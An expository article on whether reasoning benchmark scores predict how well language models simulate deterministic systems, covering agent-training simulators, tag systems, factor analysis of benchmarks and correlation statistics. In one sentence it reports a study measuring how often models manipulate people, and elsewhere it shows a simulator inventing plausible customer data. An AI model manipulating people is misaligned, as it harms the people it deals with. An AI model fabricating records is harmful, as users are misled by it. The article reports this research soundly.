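# Does strength on reasoning benchmarks predict how well language models simulate deterministic systems?

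## What it means for a language model to simulate a deterministic system

A large language model is an AI system trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers increasingly run such models as agents. The model picks an action, such as a shell command or a call to an airline's booking system, and software called the environment carries it out and sends back a result. The model then picks its next action. Training an agent takes many of these exchanges, and building environments for them is slow and expensive. Since about 2025, several groups have therefore replaced the environment with a second language model, which receives the agent's action and writes what the real environment would have sent back.

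This works better than one might expect. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 and o4-mini to invent whole customer-service interactions without access to the real databases, then trained smaller models on the result. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, improved from 23.8 to 49.3 on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-Bench, a test of tool-using agents on which GPT-4o scores 54.2. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, presents two models trained specifically to simulate environments. They learned from more than ten million recorded interactions and imitate seven kinds of environment, including terminals, browsers and Android phones.

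Anyone who wants a language model to stand in for a deterministic system, such as a booking system, has to choose a model, and benchmark scores are the easiest numbers to find. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. People treat scores on reasoning benchmarks, such as AIME (competition mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions), as a measure of how well a model reasons. These scores would help with the choice if models that reason well also simulated systems faithfully, but published papers disagree on whether they do. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for this kind of simulation, calls the ability "orthogonal" to general reasoning. In *Computational Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Wu, Han and colleagues (2025) had models work through the steps of a small abstract machine and report that the scores correlate with scores on reasoning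 benchmarks. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about what the terms mean, so this section starts with the terms.

### States, actions and transitions

In a deterministic system, the current state and the action taken determine exactly one next state. The state is everything about the system at one moment that its rules need to determine what happens next, and a transition is one step from a state to the next. In symbols, s' = T(s, a), where s is the state, a the action, T the system's rules and s' the next state. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, expresses this as a probability of 1 for one next state and 0 for every other. One of its examples is Baba Is AI, a grid puzzle where the player pushes objects and words, and each push has one exact result.

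Real software can fit the definition if everything that affects its output counts as an input. A login system that stamps each session with the time will give different results for the same request made twice, so it is deterministic only if the clock reading is one of the inputs. Liu and colleagues add such "runtime inputs" to the formula and hold them fixed. A model that never sees the clock can get the timestamp right only by luck, so a wrong timestamp is poor evidence that it misunderstands the system's rules.

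Most environments also return a message, which is separate from the new state. A booking system may reply "confirmed" while it removes a seat from the flight's availability, charges a card and writes a log entry. The agent sees only the reply, but the next reply depends on those other changes.

### A system small enough to run by hand

Wu and colleagues print a system that fits on one line. The state is a row of letters. At each step, read the first letter, append that letter's replacement to the end of the row, then delete the first two letters. The replacements are A → EDABC, B → D, C → EEEDD, D → BC and E → D. Because each step deletes two letters, this is a 2-tag system. Start from BAEEC:

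| Step | State | Letter read | After appending | After deleting two (next state) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BAEEC | B | BAEECD | EECD |
| 2 | EECD | E | EECDD | CDD |
| 3 | CDD | C | CDDEEEDD | DEEEDD |

The system halts when fewer than two letters remain. Here that happens at step 18, when a single D is left. The only action is "take a step", so the formula can omit a, and the next state depends only on s.

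The table requires getting every letter right, but no insight or knowledge of the world. Suppose someone deletes one letter instead of two at step 1 and writes AEECD. At step 2 they correctly read A, append EDABC and delete two letters, which gives ECDEDABC instead of CDD. Every later state is also wrong, even though they follow the rules at every step after the first mistake.

The example is small, but tag systems that delete two or more letters per step are Turing-complete, meaning that with suitable rules they can carry out any computation a computer can. Wu and colleagues chose them for this reason.

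### Simulation ability and the forms it takes

Simulation ability is how accurately a model predicts the transitions of a deterministic system from its rules, without running code. *EnvSimBench* defines it similarly: the rules are the program code behind each action, and the model must also predict the returned message.

The words "from its rules" matter because, if the prompt leaves the rules out, a wrong prediction may only mean that the model did not know them. In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 predict the next state in 31 small text games, with and without rules in the prompt. Some changes in these games follow directly from the player's action (the player turns on a tap, so the tap is on), and others follow from the game's own dynamics (the tap is on, so the cup under it fills). For changes of the second kind, GPT-4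 predicted the full state correctly 44.1% of the time with a set of written rules and 24.4% without.

Their task is the simplest form of simulation, a single transition with the complete current state in the prompt. Every item starts from a correct state, so the model's earlier mistakes don't carry over. GPT-4 predicted at most 59.9% of whole transitions correctly when something changed. GPT-4 is an old model, and specialised models have since done far better. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), cites single-step accuracy of around 99% in structured text worlds such as ALFWorld, a simulated household, in its discussion of models fine-tuned on recorded transitions.

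Longer runs of transitions are harder because the model predicts each state from the one it predicted before. Wang and colleagues point out that at 59.9% accuracy per step, the chance of getting ten steps right is under 1% if errors simply compound. At 99% per step, that chance is about 90% for ten steps and 37% for a hundred. There are also two reasonable ways to score a run. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total while looking up one number after another in a list. They distinguish step accuracy, which measures whether an update is right given the model's previous total, from task accuracy, which measures whether everything has been right so far. The person who deleted one letter too few in the tag system would score well on step accuracy and zero on task accuracy.

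Agent training mostly uses another form, in which nobody writes down the state. The simulator must infer the current state from the opening situation and the history of actions and replies. *Qwen-AgentWorld* defines its models as predicting the next reply from a system prompt, everything that has happened so far and the current action. *OccuBench* (2026), which tests agents in simulated workplaces such as a hotel's revenue desk, likewise leaves the state to be "maintained implicitly" in the model's context window, the text it can process at one time. If the agent deleted a file forty commands ago, only the record of that command shows that the file is gone. Keeping the state correct over many transitions when nothing restates it is called state tracking. A wrong reply could come from bad tracking or from a bad prediction at the last step, and the reply alone does not show which. EnvSimBench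 supplies the state on every item to exclude tracking from the measurement.

So "models are bad at simulation" can mean at least three things, and a model may well be good at one and poor at another.

Simulation scores can also depend heavily on whether a model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Many current models do so in thinking mode and answer directly in non-thinking mode. Researchers turn thinking off through a switch in the model's interface, a short prefix in the prompt, or a plain instruction. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) used the instruction "No explanation, no words, no reasoning, just the number." In the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, failed at even four steps in one go, while R1, its thinking counterpart, could do over a hundred. A simulation score is therefore hard to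 interpret unless the mode is reported. Liu and colleagues ran their main comparison in non-thinking mode.

### Neighbouring abilities

Several other skills go by the name of simulation or "world modelling", and results about them leak into arguments about simulation ability.

Writing a program that simulates a system is different from simulating the system directly. *TESS* (2026), which describes a planning system for household robots, rejects asking a language model for each next state because this is costly and prone to hallucination. Instead, the language model writes one Python function per type of action, and the functions compute the next state. Li, Wang and colleagues distinguish methods in which the language model itself computes the transition from those in which it writes code that a machine runs to predict the next state. A language model that writes good code need not be good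 at working through its execution step by step.

A planner must find actions that lead from a given state to a goal, whereas a simulator is given a state and an action and must find the next state. Planners often need to simulate candidate actions to see where they lead, but simulation doesn't require planning. In the tag system, for example, there are no actions to choose.

A test can also hide the rules and ask the model to discover them. *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?* (Menaged, Lior and colleagues, 2026) does this with deterministic finite automata. An automaton of this kind has a handful of internal states. It reads a word letter by letter, moves to a new state at each letter, and accepts or rejects the word according to its final state. To identify a hidden automaton, agents could ask whether it accepts a given word, or propose an automaton and receive a counterexample if the proposal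 was wrong. One hidden automaton accepted every word containing at least one b. Gemini 3.1 Pro first proposed an automaton that accepts nothing and received the counterexample bba. It then proposed one that accepts everything, received aaa, and got theDFA right on the next guess.

The models did much worse on larger automata. In 480 runs across six models, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 85% of the tasks with four or five internal states, but no model solved more than 25% of those with eight or nine. The three models that ran without a reasoning mechanism solved no tasks with four or more states. Two classic algorithms, L* and TTT, solved every task. Even when Gemini succeeded at the larger sizes, it used about 46% more questions than TTT.

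Menaged and colleagues also studied how the models failed. They took the answers collected in each failed run and ran standard algorithms that learn from fixed data on them. If none of the algorithms could recover the automaton, they classed the run as a planning failure, because the model's questions had been poor. If at least one could, they classed it as a reasoning failure, because the answers contained enough information but the model had not inferred the automaton from them. All the models showed both kinds of failure. Their questions also got worse as a run went on. After about sixty steps, roughly one in five questions from even the most consistent model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, could already be answered from earlier results.

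These tasks test induction, here the ability to infer an automaton's rules. A model could fail all of them and still run a nine-state automaton without error if given its transition table, so a poor score is only weak evidence of poor simulation. It is some evidence because weak simulation would make inference harder, since checking a guess against the answers so far means running the guessed automaton on each word.

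Producing feedback that only looks realistic is the last neighbouring task, and the easiest to mistake for simulating a deterministic system. Li, Inan and colleagues show their simulator answering a request for a customer's details when the customer's record appears nowhere in the prompt. The model writes in its reasoning that the remaining fields "can be filled with plausible data", then invents an email address, a street address and a date of birth. Such output may be good training material. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* that agents do not need perfectly realistic environments so long as the experience is varied, informative and causally sensible, and the gains on τ²-Bench suggest they may be right. But a real database holds one date of birth for that customer, and the simulator could not have derived it from the prompt. When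 the prompt does not contain the system's state, the model has no correct transition to compute.

Plausible output can hide errors even when the state is available. Liu and colleagues score the returned message and the new state separately because a model can match the message exactly and still get the state wrong, in which case the agent doesn't notice the error. Edwardsson (2026) encountered the same issue in *WorldTUI*, a hobby project. He trained a 360-million-parameter model to act as a terminal with no shell or file system behind it, and wanted to know whether it could keep a consistent world "or just generate convincing terminal output". This can be tested by writing something to a file and asking for it back a few commands later, and his model usually returns what was written.

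### Hard cases

If a model translates the tag system into Python and runs the program in a code interpreter, it has shown that it can write a simulator, so the definition excludes the result. Some tool use is still compatible with the definition. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives its simulating agent tools for looking up the environment's rules and reading the current session state, after which the agent submits the transition. The model still has to predict the transition, so this counts as single-step simulation, but it provides little evidence about state tracking because the model can look up the state instead of remembering it.

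Long multiplication is a less clear case, though the schoolbook method is certainly a deterministic system. In the version that *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) gives, the state is the current column, the carry and the digits written so far. Each step adds the column's digit products to the carry, writes down the last digit of the sum and carries the rest. For 62 × 79, the units column gives 2 × 9 = 18, so the method writes 8 and carries 1. The tens column gives 2 × 7 + 6 × 9 + 1 = 69, so it writes 9 and carries 6. The hundreds column gives 6 × 7 + 6 = 48, which completes the answer, 4898.

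When a model writes out its steps, we can see which transition failed. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) shows Qwen3-8B attempting this same product in the more familiar layout with one row per digit. The model got both rows right, 558 and 4340, but gave their sum as 4858. In the tens column, it wrote 5 instead of 9 for 5 + 4, and the addition has no carries that could explain the error.

But a correct product alone does not show that a model simulated anything. The two layouts reach the same answer through different states, and a model might use neither. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* reports that most models get more than 90% of three-digit multiplications right with no written working, while even frontier models cannot do five-digit ones that way. The models may be solving the three-digit problems by a method nothing like the schoolbook one. It seems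 fairest to call multiplication a test of simulation when the task specifies the procedure and checks the intermediate states, and a test of arithmetic otherwise.

The remaining case is the hardest to classify as simulation or reasoning. A model in thinking mode receives the tag system, writes out EECD, then CDD, then DEEEDD, and reports the final row.

A model that writes out intermediate steps is simulating under the definition above, which concerns whether the predicted state is right and does not limit how much the model writes first, as long as no code runs. It is also reasoning under the definition in Wu and colleagues, who describe reasoning as selecting appropriate rules and applying them faithfully step by step, and who call the tag-system task "computational reasoning". Simulators built for agent training also combine the two. Chen and colleagues' simulator, for example, reasons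 explicitly in writing about what the action would cause before it predicts the next state. Turning thinking off does not fully separate simulation from reasoning, because a prompt can still require every intermediate row as part of the answer, as Wu and colleagues' prompt does.

Sinha and colleagues resist this usage. They separate planning, which is deciding what steps to take, from execution, which is carrying them out, and argue that people have mistaken failures of execution for an inability to reason. The distinction is useful, and simulation falls under execution. But they define a reasoning task as one that requires planning the steps and then executing them, so under either usage, solving a reasoning problem includes following some rules faithfully.

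A simple calculation shows how reasoning scores can depend on the same step-by-step accuracy that simulation requires. Suppose a model finds a workable method for a problem with probability q, then executes each of the method's n steps correctly with probability p. If errors are independent and the model never catches one, it solves the problem with probability q × pⁿ. Suppose two models both have q = 0.8 and each problem takes twenty steps. A model with p = 0.99 solves about 65% of the problems, while one with p = 0.95 solves about 29%, a difference due entirely to execution. If the models instead have p = 0.999 and p = 0.9999, they solve about 78% and 80%, so their reasoning scores barely differ. Yet over a simulation of a thousand transitions, the first would finish without error about 37% of the time and the second about 90%.

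The formula is only approximate, because real models catch some of their mistakes. Still, simulation seems unlikely to be strictly independent of reasoning scores, since both require accurate execution. A more promising claim is that q and p vary separately from one model to the next. Testing this requires measuring q and p separately, but reasoning benchmarks mostly grade final answers, which depend on both q and pⁿ.

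## What reasoning benchmark scores measure, and whether models have one general ability

To show that simulation ability is independent of reasoning ability, researchers need a way to measure reasoning. They usually use scores from a few public tests, or an index that combines many tests. Scores on these tests are so closely correlated across models that it is hard to say whether they measure reasoning in particular or something broader.

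### The tests behind a reasoning score

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, used ten tests that they regard as standard measures of a model's intelligence and practical skill:

| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics |
| AIME 2025 | Solve school competition mathematics with whole-number answers |
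| MMLU-Pro | Answer multiple-choice exam questions in subjects from law to engineering |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer questions written by experts in many academic fields |
| LiveCodeBench | Write programs for coding-contest problems |
| SciCode | Write code for scientific research problems |
| Terminal-Bench | Complete tasks at a computer's command line |
| τ²-Bench | Help a simulated customer, using tools and following a company's policy |
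| IFBench | Obey exact, checkable constraints on the form of an answer |
| AA-LCR | Answer questions that draw on long documents |

Of these benchmarks, AIME comes closest to testing pure reasoning. GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro also depend on knowledge, and IFBench depends on following instructions carefully. None of the ten requires the model to predict the next state from a given state and action.

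Some of these benchmarks no longer separate the best models. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) fitted growth curves to the best scores up to December 2025, and the curve for GPQA Diamond levels off at about 92%. AIME can hardly separate the leading models of late 2026, because it is easier than the International Mathematical Olympiad, where language models had reached gold-medal standard by 2025, as Kearns (2025) notes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. The same is probably true of MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and τ²-Bench. The other five may still separate the best models somewhat, but many tests that were hard in 2025 are now largely solved, so a small lead on any of them is weak evidence.

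Because individual benchmarks become less useful over time, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many of them into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The fitted capability is 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5, so on an imaginary benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 2, GPT-4 would score 31% and GPT-5 79%.

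Ho and colleagues chose the values that best matched 1,324 real scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These scores fill only about a fifth of the full table, but they overlap enough to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The researchers use a single number for each model because it is simple, though they accept that it cannot fully capture what a model can do. The formula works fairly well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Some of its errors follow a pattern. Claude models do better than predicted on a test of repairing real software and worse on one that uses images, while Gemini models tend to do the reverse.

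### How factor analysis works

One number can stand in for many tests only if models that do well on one also do well on the others. Factor analysis is the usual way to check. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. These scores are invented:

| Model | Maths | Science | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| B | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| C | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| D | 70 | 80 | 40 |
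| E | 90 | 70 | 60 |

The correlation, r, between two columns is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely they rise and fall together. Here it is 0.8 between maths and science, 0.8 between maths and coding, and 0.7 between science and coding. All three correlations are positive, a pattern psychologists call a positive manifold.

A factor is a hidden quantity that could produce these correlations. Put every column on the same scale, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and suppose that each score has two parts:

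score = λ × f + e

Here f is the model's level on the factor, which is the same for every test. The loading, λ, is how strongly the test depends on the factor, and e is the part of the score specific to that test. If the e terms are unrelated to each other and to f, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.956 for maths and 0.837 for both science and coding fit the table, since 0.956 × 0.837 = 0.80 and 0.837 × 0.837 = 0.70. A test's squared loading is the share of its variance (the spread of its scores) that the factor accounts for, which is 91% for maths and 70% for each of the others, or 77% on average.

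Three tests are too few to check whether a single factor is enough, because three loadings can usually be found to match three correlations. With ten tests, ten loadings have to match 45 correlations, so a single factor can fail to fit. For example, if the coding tests correlated with each other more strongly than their loadings predicted, the analyst would need a second factor. Many researchers choose the number of factors by parallel analysis. They run the same procedure on random tables of the same size and keep only the factors that are larger than those from the random tables.

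Some studies instead use principal component analysis, a closely related method. It finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variance, without a separate e for each test.

### From three factors to one

The first studies disagreed about whether models have one general ability. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. Together the factors accounted for 82% of the variance. But 29 models is a small sample, and the three factors fit the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on a standard index where 0.90 is the usual minimum. The factors were also correlated, at 0.51 for comprehension and reasoning.

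Two of the tasks are close to simulation. In bAbI, the model reads short stories, such as ones about people carrying objects from room to room, and says where things are. In Dyck, it closes a row of brackets in the right order. bAbI loaded on the reasoning factor at only 0.40 and Dyck at 0.28, while a set of school arithmetic problems loaded at 0.96. This hints that tracking a changing state might be a separate ability from other reasoning, but the evidence comes from GPT-3-era models and an analysis that fit the data poorly. Both tasks are also almost certainly too easy to separate the best models now.

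*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) analyzed scores on 12 tests for 591 models, the number left after removing near-duplicates from 3,862 on a public leaderboard. Ilić and Gignac expected four abilities under a general one, as in a leading theory of human intelligence, but that structure did not fit the data. A single general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, and there was one smaller factor for knowledge and reading. In people, the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50%. Ilić and Gignac warn that their tests were narrower than a human intelligence battery, which may have inflated the 66% figure.

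Haznitrama and colleagues analysed more recent data, the scores of 156 models on the ten tests in the table above. Parallel analysis also pointed to a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. Loadings ranged from 0.94 for GPQA Diamond to 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, with AIME at 0.87 and τ²-Bench at 0.82. So scores on a science exam (GPQA Diamond) and a customer-service task (τ²-Bench) both largely reflect the same factor.

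Reasoning scores are therefore less specific to reasoning than their name suggests. Kearns points out that if a mathematics test correlates no better with other mathematics tests than with geography trivia, the scores give no evidence of a specifically mathematical ability. Epoch AI found only a small gap between benchmarks in the same category, which had a median correlation of 0.79, and benchmarks in different categories, which had a median correlation of 0.68. An ability independent of reasoning scores would therefore have to be nearly independent of everything else that benchmarks measure.

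The size of the general factor depends on which models and benchmarks are analyzed. When Krakauer ran a principal component analysis on 19 models' scores on five older tests, the first component captured 90% of the variance. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which uses a wider range of benchmarks, reports that the first component captured about half.

Krakauer also ran the analysis separately by period on four of the older tests. The first component's share fell from 92% among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among four released from September 2024 onwards, by which time models trained to reason at length had been released. Four models are too few to establish that abilities are becoming less closely related, as Krakauer acknowledges. The share might also have fallen because strong models were bunched near the top of the old tests,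 which would weaken the correlations even if the relationship between abilities hadn't changed.

Smaller components may capture differences between models that a single score leaves out. The second component in Epoch AI's data gives positive weight to agent tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weight to vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness", but the component is only borderline significant. The second component in Krakauer's analysis separates school arithmetic and short programs, which he calls the execution side, from competition mathematics and graduate science, which he calls the reasoning side. This resembles the distinction between executing steps and planning them, but the component accounts for 7% of the variance and fails the usual test for retaining a component.

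### Tests built to measure something else

Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three neuropsychological tests and gave them to ten models to see whether the tests would capture abilities that ordinary benchmarks miss. In Raven's matrices, the model works out the missing cell of a three-by-three pattern. In the Wisconsin card test, it sorts cards by a rule that changes without warning. In the spatial memory test, it searches boxes for a token that moves to a new box each time the model finds it, so the model has to work out from its past choices which boxes are still worth opening.

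Models' average scores on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on eleven ordinary benchmarks, even though none of those benchmarks resembles a card-sorting test.

Scores on Raven's matrices presented as images were the exception, correlating with the benchmark average at only 0.09. The results by pattern type explain the low correlation, since Qwen3-VL-235B, an open model, solved about 49% of the picture puzzles and GPT-5 about 28%, although GPT-5 is much stronger elsewhere. The 0.09 is a rough estimate because it comes from only ten models, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

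Even if the correlation is near zero, that does not necessarily show a separate kind of abstract reasoning. Across the three tests, the models did better with text than with images, and in their written reasoning on the picture puzzles they described visual features that were not there. Much of the gap may come from misreading the pictures. A simulation test could have a similar problem if models work out the next state correctly but lose points because the output format is unfamiliar.

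### One ability, or a by-product of progress

Factor analysis can show that a single quantity would account for the correlations, but not what that quantity is. Epoch AI describes two possibilities that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, many separate abilities improve together because developers work on all of them.

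Model size, training compute and release date can have the same effect as developers' efforts. Suppose two abilities have nothing in common except that each generation of models is better at both. If differences between generations make up 75% of the variance on a test of each ability, and differences within a generation are unrelated, the two tests correlate at 0.75 across the whole pool and at zero within any one generation. A factor analysis of the whole pool would find a strong general factor that reflected only the generation. Epoch AI notes that correlations between real benchmarks are higher when the results span many years, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

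Kearns makes the most detailed case that the general factor is an illusion produced by differences in model size. He used results for 4,395 open models on 19 groups of puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, a 2022 test that is now too easy to separate leading models. An ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variance the puzzle groups shared. A model's number of parameters predicted its score on that factor moderately well (R² = 0.47). When Kearns included size in the analysis and allowed scores to follow an S-shaped curve, the dominant factor split into three, which explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

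His own results do not support that. A version with the S-shaped curve but without size split in almost the same way, into 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve seems to have broken up the general factor with little contribution from size. Removing the effect of size from the scores lowered the average correlation between puzzle groups only from 0.64 to 0.48. Size alone also predicted scores on a held-out group much worse than factors drawn from the other puzzles did, with an average squared error of 3.56 against 1.16. Size clearly matters, but the scores share something beyond it. That could be a common ability, or better training data and methods, which a parameter count does not capture.

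Kearns's third factor bears more directly on simulation. It loads on puzzles that need several steps, including Tracking shuffled objects. In a typical item, people swap balls in pairs and the model says who ends up with which ball. This is a small deterministic system: the state is who holds which ball, and each swap is a transition. The factor appears mostly in the largest models. Temporal sequences, another of these puzzles, was the hardest of all 19 to predict from the rest.

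There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. The prediction test fitted its formula to the weakest 80% of scores and predicted the strongest 20%, so it would predict any late-appearing skill poorly, however closely that skill was tied to the others. The leaderboard also scored the answer letter to which each model gave the highest probability, so no model wrote out the swaps before answering. The separate factor may reflect the ability to track a state without written working, and may tell us little about models in thinking mode.

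A middle position comes from the long debate over human intelligence. Krakauer recalls a 1916 proposal by the psychologist Godfrey Thomson that each test draws on a sample of many small mental processes, and that scores correlate because the samples overlap. On this view, there is a general factor in the scores, but no general ability produces it. This fits language models quite well, since simulation and reasoning problems both require accurate execution, which could be one of the shared processes.

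### What each reading predicts for a simulation test

A general factor describes only the kinds of test used to derive it. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (Holm, Hansen and Nielsen, 2024) found that one component captured 75% of the variance across eight tests in Danish. Yet the overall Danish score correlated at only about 0.5 with established English benchmarks, with wide uncertainty because few models had been tested on both. *AGC-Bench* (2026), a set of creativity tests, found a single factor that captured 81.5% of the variance across 83 models, and the paper seriously considers that this factor may be general capability. A set of simulation tests would probably also produce a strong factor. Whether it was separate from the reasoning factor would depend on how the two correlated.

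If models have one underlying ability, scores on a new simulation test should correlate with the general factor even among models of similar size and age. Models should also get better at simulation as they improve in general, with no special training. If the general factor is instead a by-product of newer and larger models being better at most things, simulation and reasoning scores would still correlate in a pool of models of mixed age and size, but the correlation should shrink among similar models. A developer who trained specifically for simulation could then produce a model that was excellent at it and mediocre at AIME, and without that training, simulation could lag behind.

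So a strong correlation across a mixed pool of models is not evidence for one reading over the other. A correlation near zero in such a pool would be surprising under either reading, and the first things to check would be the test's format, its noise, and whether the models ran in thinking mode.

Epoch AI suggests telling the two worlds apart by testing models on something unusual that they have not trained on, and a simulation benchmark is a reasonable candidate. But outsiders do not know what was in the models' training data, so they cannot be sure what counts as unusual. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks on which top models do badly attract more attention than the rest. If so, striking cases of a strong reasoner failing at simulation would be published even if the two abilities usually went together.

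## What "orthogonal to reasoning" can mean, and what would show it

One model that reasons well but fails at simulation may or may not be evidence about how the two abilities are related, depending on what "orthogonal" means. Liu and colleagues suggest that simulation is "orthogonal to general reasoning proficiency", then add in brackets that "strong reasoning does not imply strong simulation". The claim in brackets is much weaker, and evidence for it may not support the first claim.

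### Four claims that share the word

Orthogonal lines meet at a right angle, and the statistical meaning comes from the same geometry. After subtracting each list's mean, we can treat a list of models' reasoning scores and a list of their simulation scores as two arrows, each with one coordinate per model. The correlation r is the cosine of the angle between the arrows. A right angle gives r = 0, while r = 0.8 corresponds to about 37 degrees.

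In the debate about simulation, the word can stand for at least four different claims:

| Short name | Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero correlation | Across models, simulation scores neither rise nor fall with reasoning scores | Many varied models, and an interval for r that stays close to zero |
| No guarantee | A high reasoning score does not ensure a high simulation score | One model that reliably does well on reasoning and badly on simulation |
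| Specific variance | Models differ in simulation in a way that the general factor does not explain | Two or more simulation tests that still correlate once the general factor is removed |
| Separate modifiability | Training or damage can change either ability without changing the other | Experiments that alter a model, in both directions |

"No guarantee" is so weak that it would be surprising if it were false. These eight models are invented:

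| Model | Reasoning | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 30 | 20 |
| C | 40 | 25 |
| D | 50 | 35 |
| E | 60 | 45 |
| F | 70 | 55 |
| G | 80 | 25 |
| H | 90 | 65 |

Model G has the second-best reasoning score, yet it simulates no better than C, which scores half as much on reasoning. So strong reasoning does not guarantee strong simulation. But the two scores have a correlation of 0.79 across all eight models, and the seven models other than G rank in the same order on both tests. Reporting only G's scores would be accurate but would mislead readers about the group.

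Unlike the other senses of "orthogonal", separate modifiability concerns whether one ability could be changed without changing the other. A correlation describes only the models that companies have built. Taller adults tend to weigh more, but a diet changes weight without changing height. Similarly, two abilities could correlate at 0.9 in Epoch AI's "contingent" world and still be separately trainable.

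### How many models it takes

A correlation from a handful of models is a rough estimate. The usual way to find its margin of error, due to the statistician Ronald Fisher, is to convert r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

take z ± 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models, and convert both ends back to correlations. The result is a 95% interval, so called because intervals built this way contain the true correlation about 95% of the time.

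With seven models and an observed r of exactly 0, z is 0 and the margin is 1.96/√4 = 0.98, which converts back to an interval from about −0.75 to 0.75. That interval includes 0.68, Epoch AI's median correlation between ordinary benchmarks in different categories. A result of zero across seven models would therefore be compatible with simulation being as closely tied to reasoning as those benchmarks typically are to each other. The interval around zero narrows to ±0.44 with 20 models, ±0.28 with 50 and ±0.20 with 100. Strong correlations in small samples are also uncertain, and the 0.79 in the invented table has an interval from about 0.2 to 0.96.

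Failing to find a correlation does not show that there is none. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of seven models would get a statistically significant result only about one time in five. Anyone claiming zero correlation needs to state the largest correlation they would count as negligible, then test enough models to rule out anything larger. If that limit is 0.3 in either direction, they need at least 44 models, even if the observed r is exactly 0.

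Researchers do draw strong conclusions from small samples. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) describes a study by Zaman and colleagues of how often six models manipulate people in six environments. The correlation between the models' rankings in any two environments averaged only 0.055, and Zaman and colleagues concluded that models have no stable tendency to manipulate. An average over 15 pairs of environments is better evidence than a single correlation, but all 15 pairs involve the same six models.

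The number of models in a study can also overstate how much evidence there is. Models from one family often share training data and methods, so their scores tend to be similar. If a study has 20 models from five families, and models in the same family score almost identically, it has about as much information as a study of five models. The interval around zero is then ±0.88 instead of ±0.44. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) addresses this by choosing 114 models so that no two have patterns of right and wrong answers that correlate at 0.8 or more. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which covers 53 models from 31 families, computes the interval by repeatedly resampling whole families instead of single models.

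### What makes a correlation look smaller than it is

More models help only if they differ enough. Range restriction is the weakening of a correlation when a study compares only models of similar strength. Suppose the true correlation across all models is r, and a study picks models whose reasoning scores have only a fraction u of the full spread (the standard deviation). If simulation depends on reasoning in the same way throughout the range, the study should find

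r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

For r = 0.8 and u = 0.3, this gives 0.24/0.646, or about 0.37. The correlation is lower because the study left out the weak models, even though the relationship between the abilities is the same.

Researchers who compare only "frontier" models deliberately restrict the range of ability, and companies may have already restricted it before anyone outside sees a model. Kearns points out that companies might release only models that do well in internal testing, in which case the released models would not be a random sample. If a company releases a model when it is good at either reasoning or agent work, models that are bad at both never appear, which could push the correlation between the two abilities below zero.

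Noise in the tests also weakens correlations, an effect called attenuation. A test's reliability is the share of the variance in its scores that reflects real differences between models. It is low when the test has few questions or when a model's answers change from run to run. The observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. If the true correlation is 0.8, the reasoning test's reliability is 0.9 and the simulation test's is 0.6, the observed correlation is 0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.6), or about 0.59. If the reliabilities are known, dividing the observed correlation by the same square root corrects for attenuation. This also increases the margin of error, so it doesn't fix the imprecision of a study with only seven models.

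Range restriction makes noise a bigger problem, because noise accounts for a larger share of the score differences between similar models. If the same two tests were given to a group whose true reasoning ability has 30% of the full spread, a true correlation of 0.8 would be measured as about 0.15. A study would need more than 300 models to have a good chance of detecting a correlation that small.

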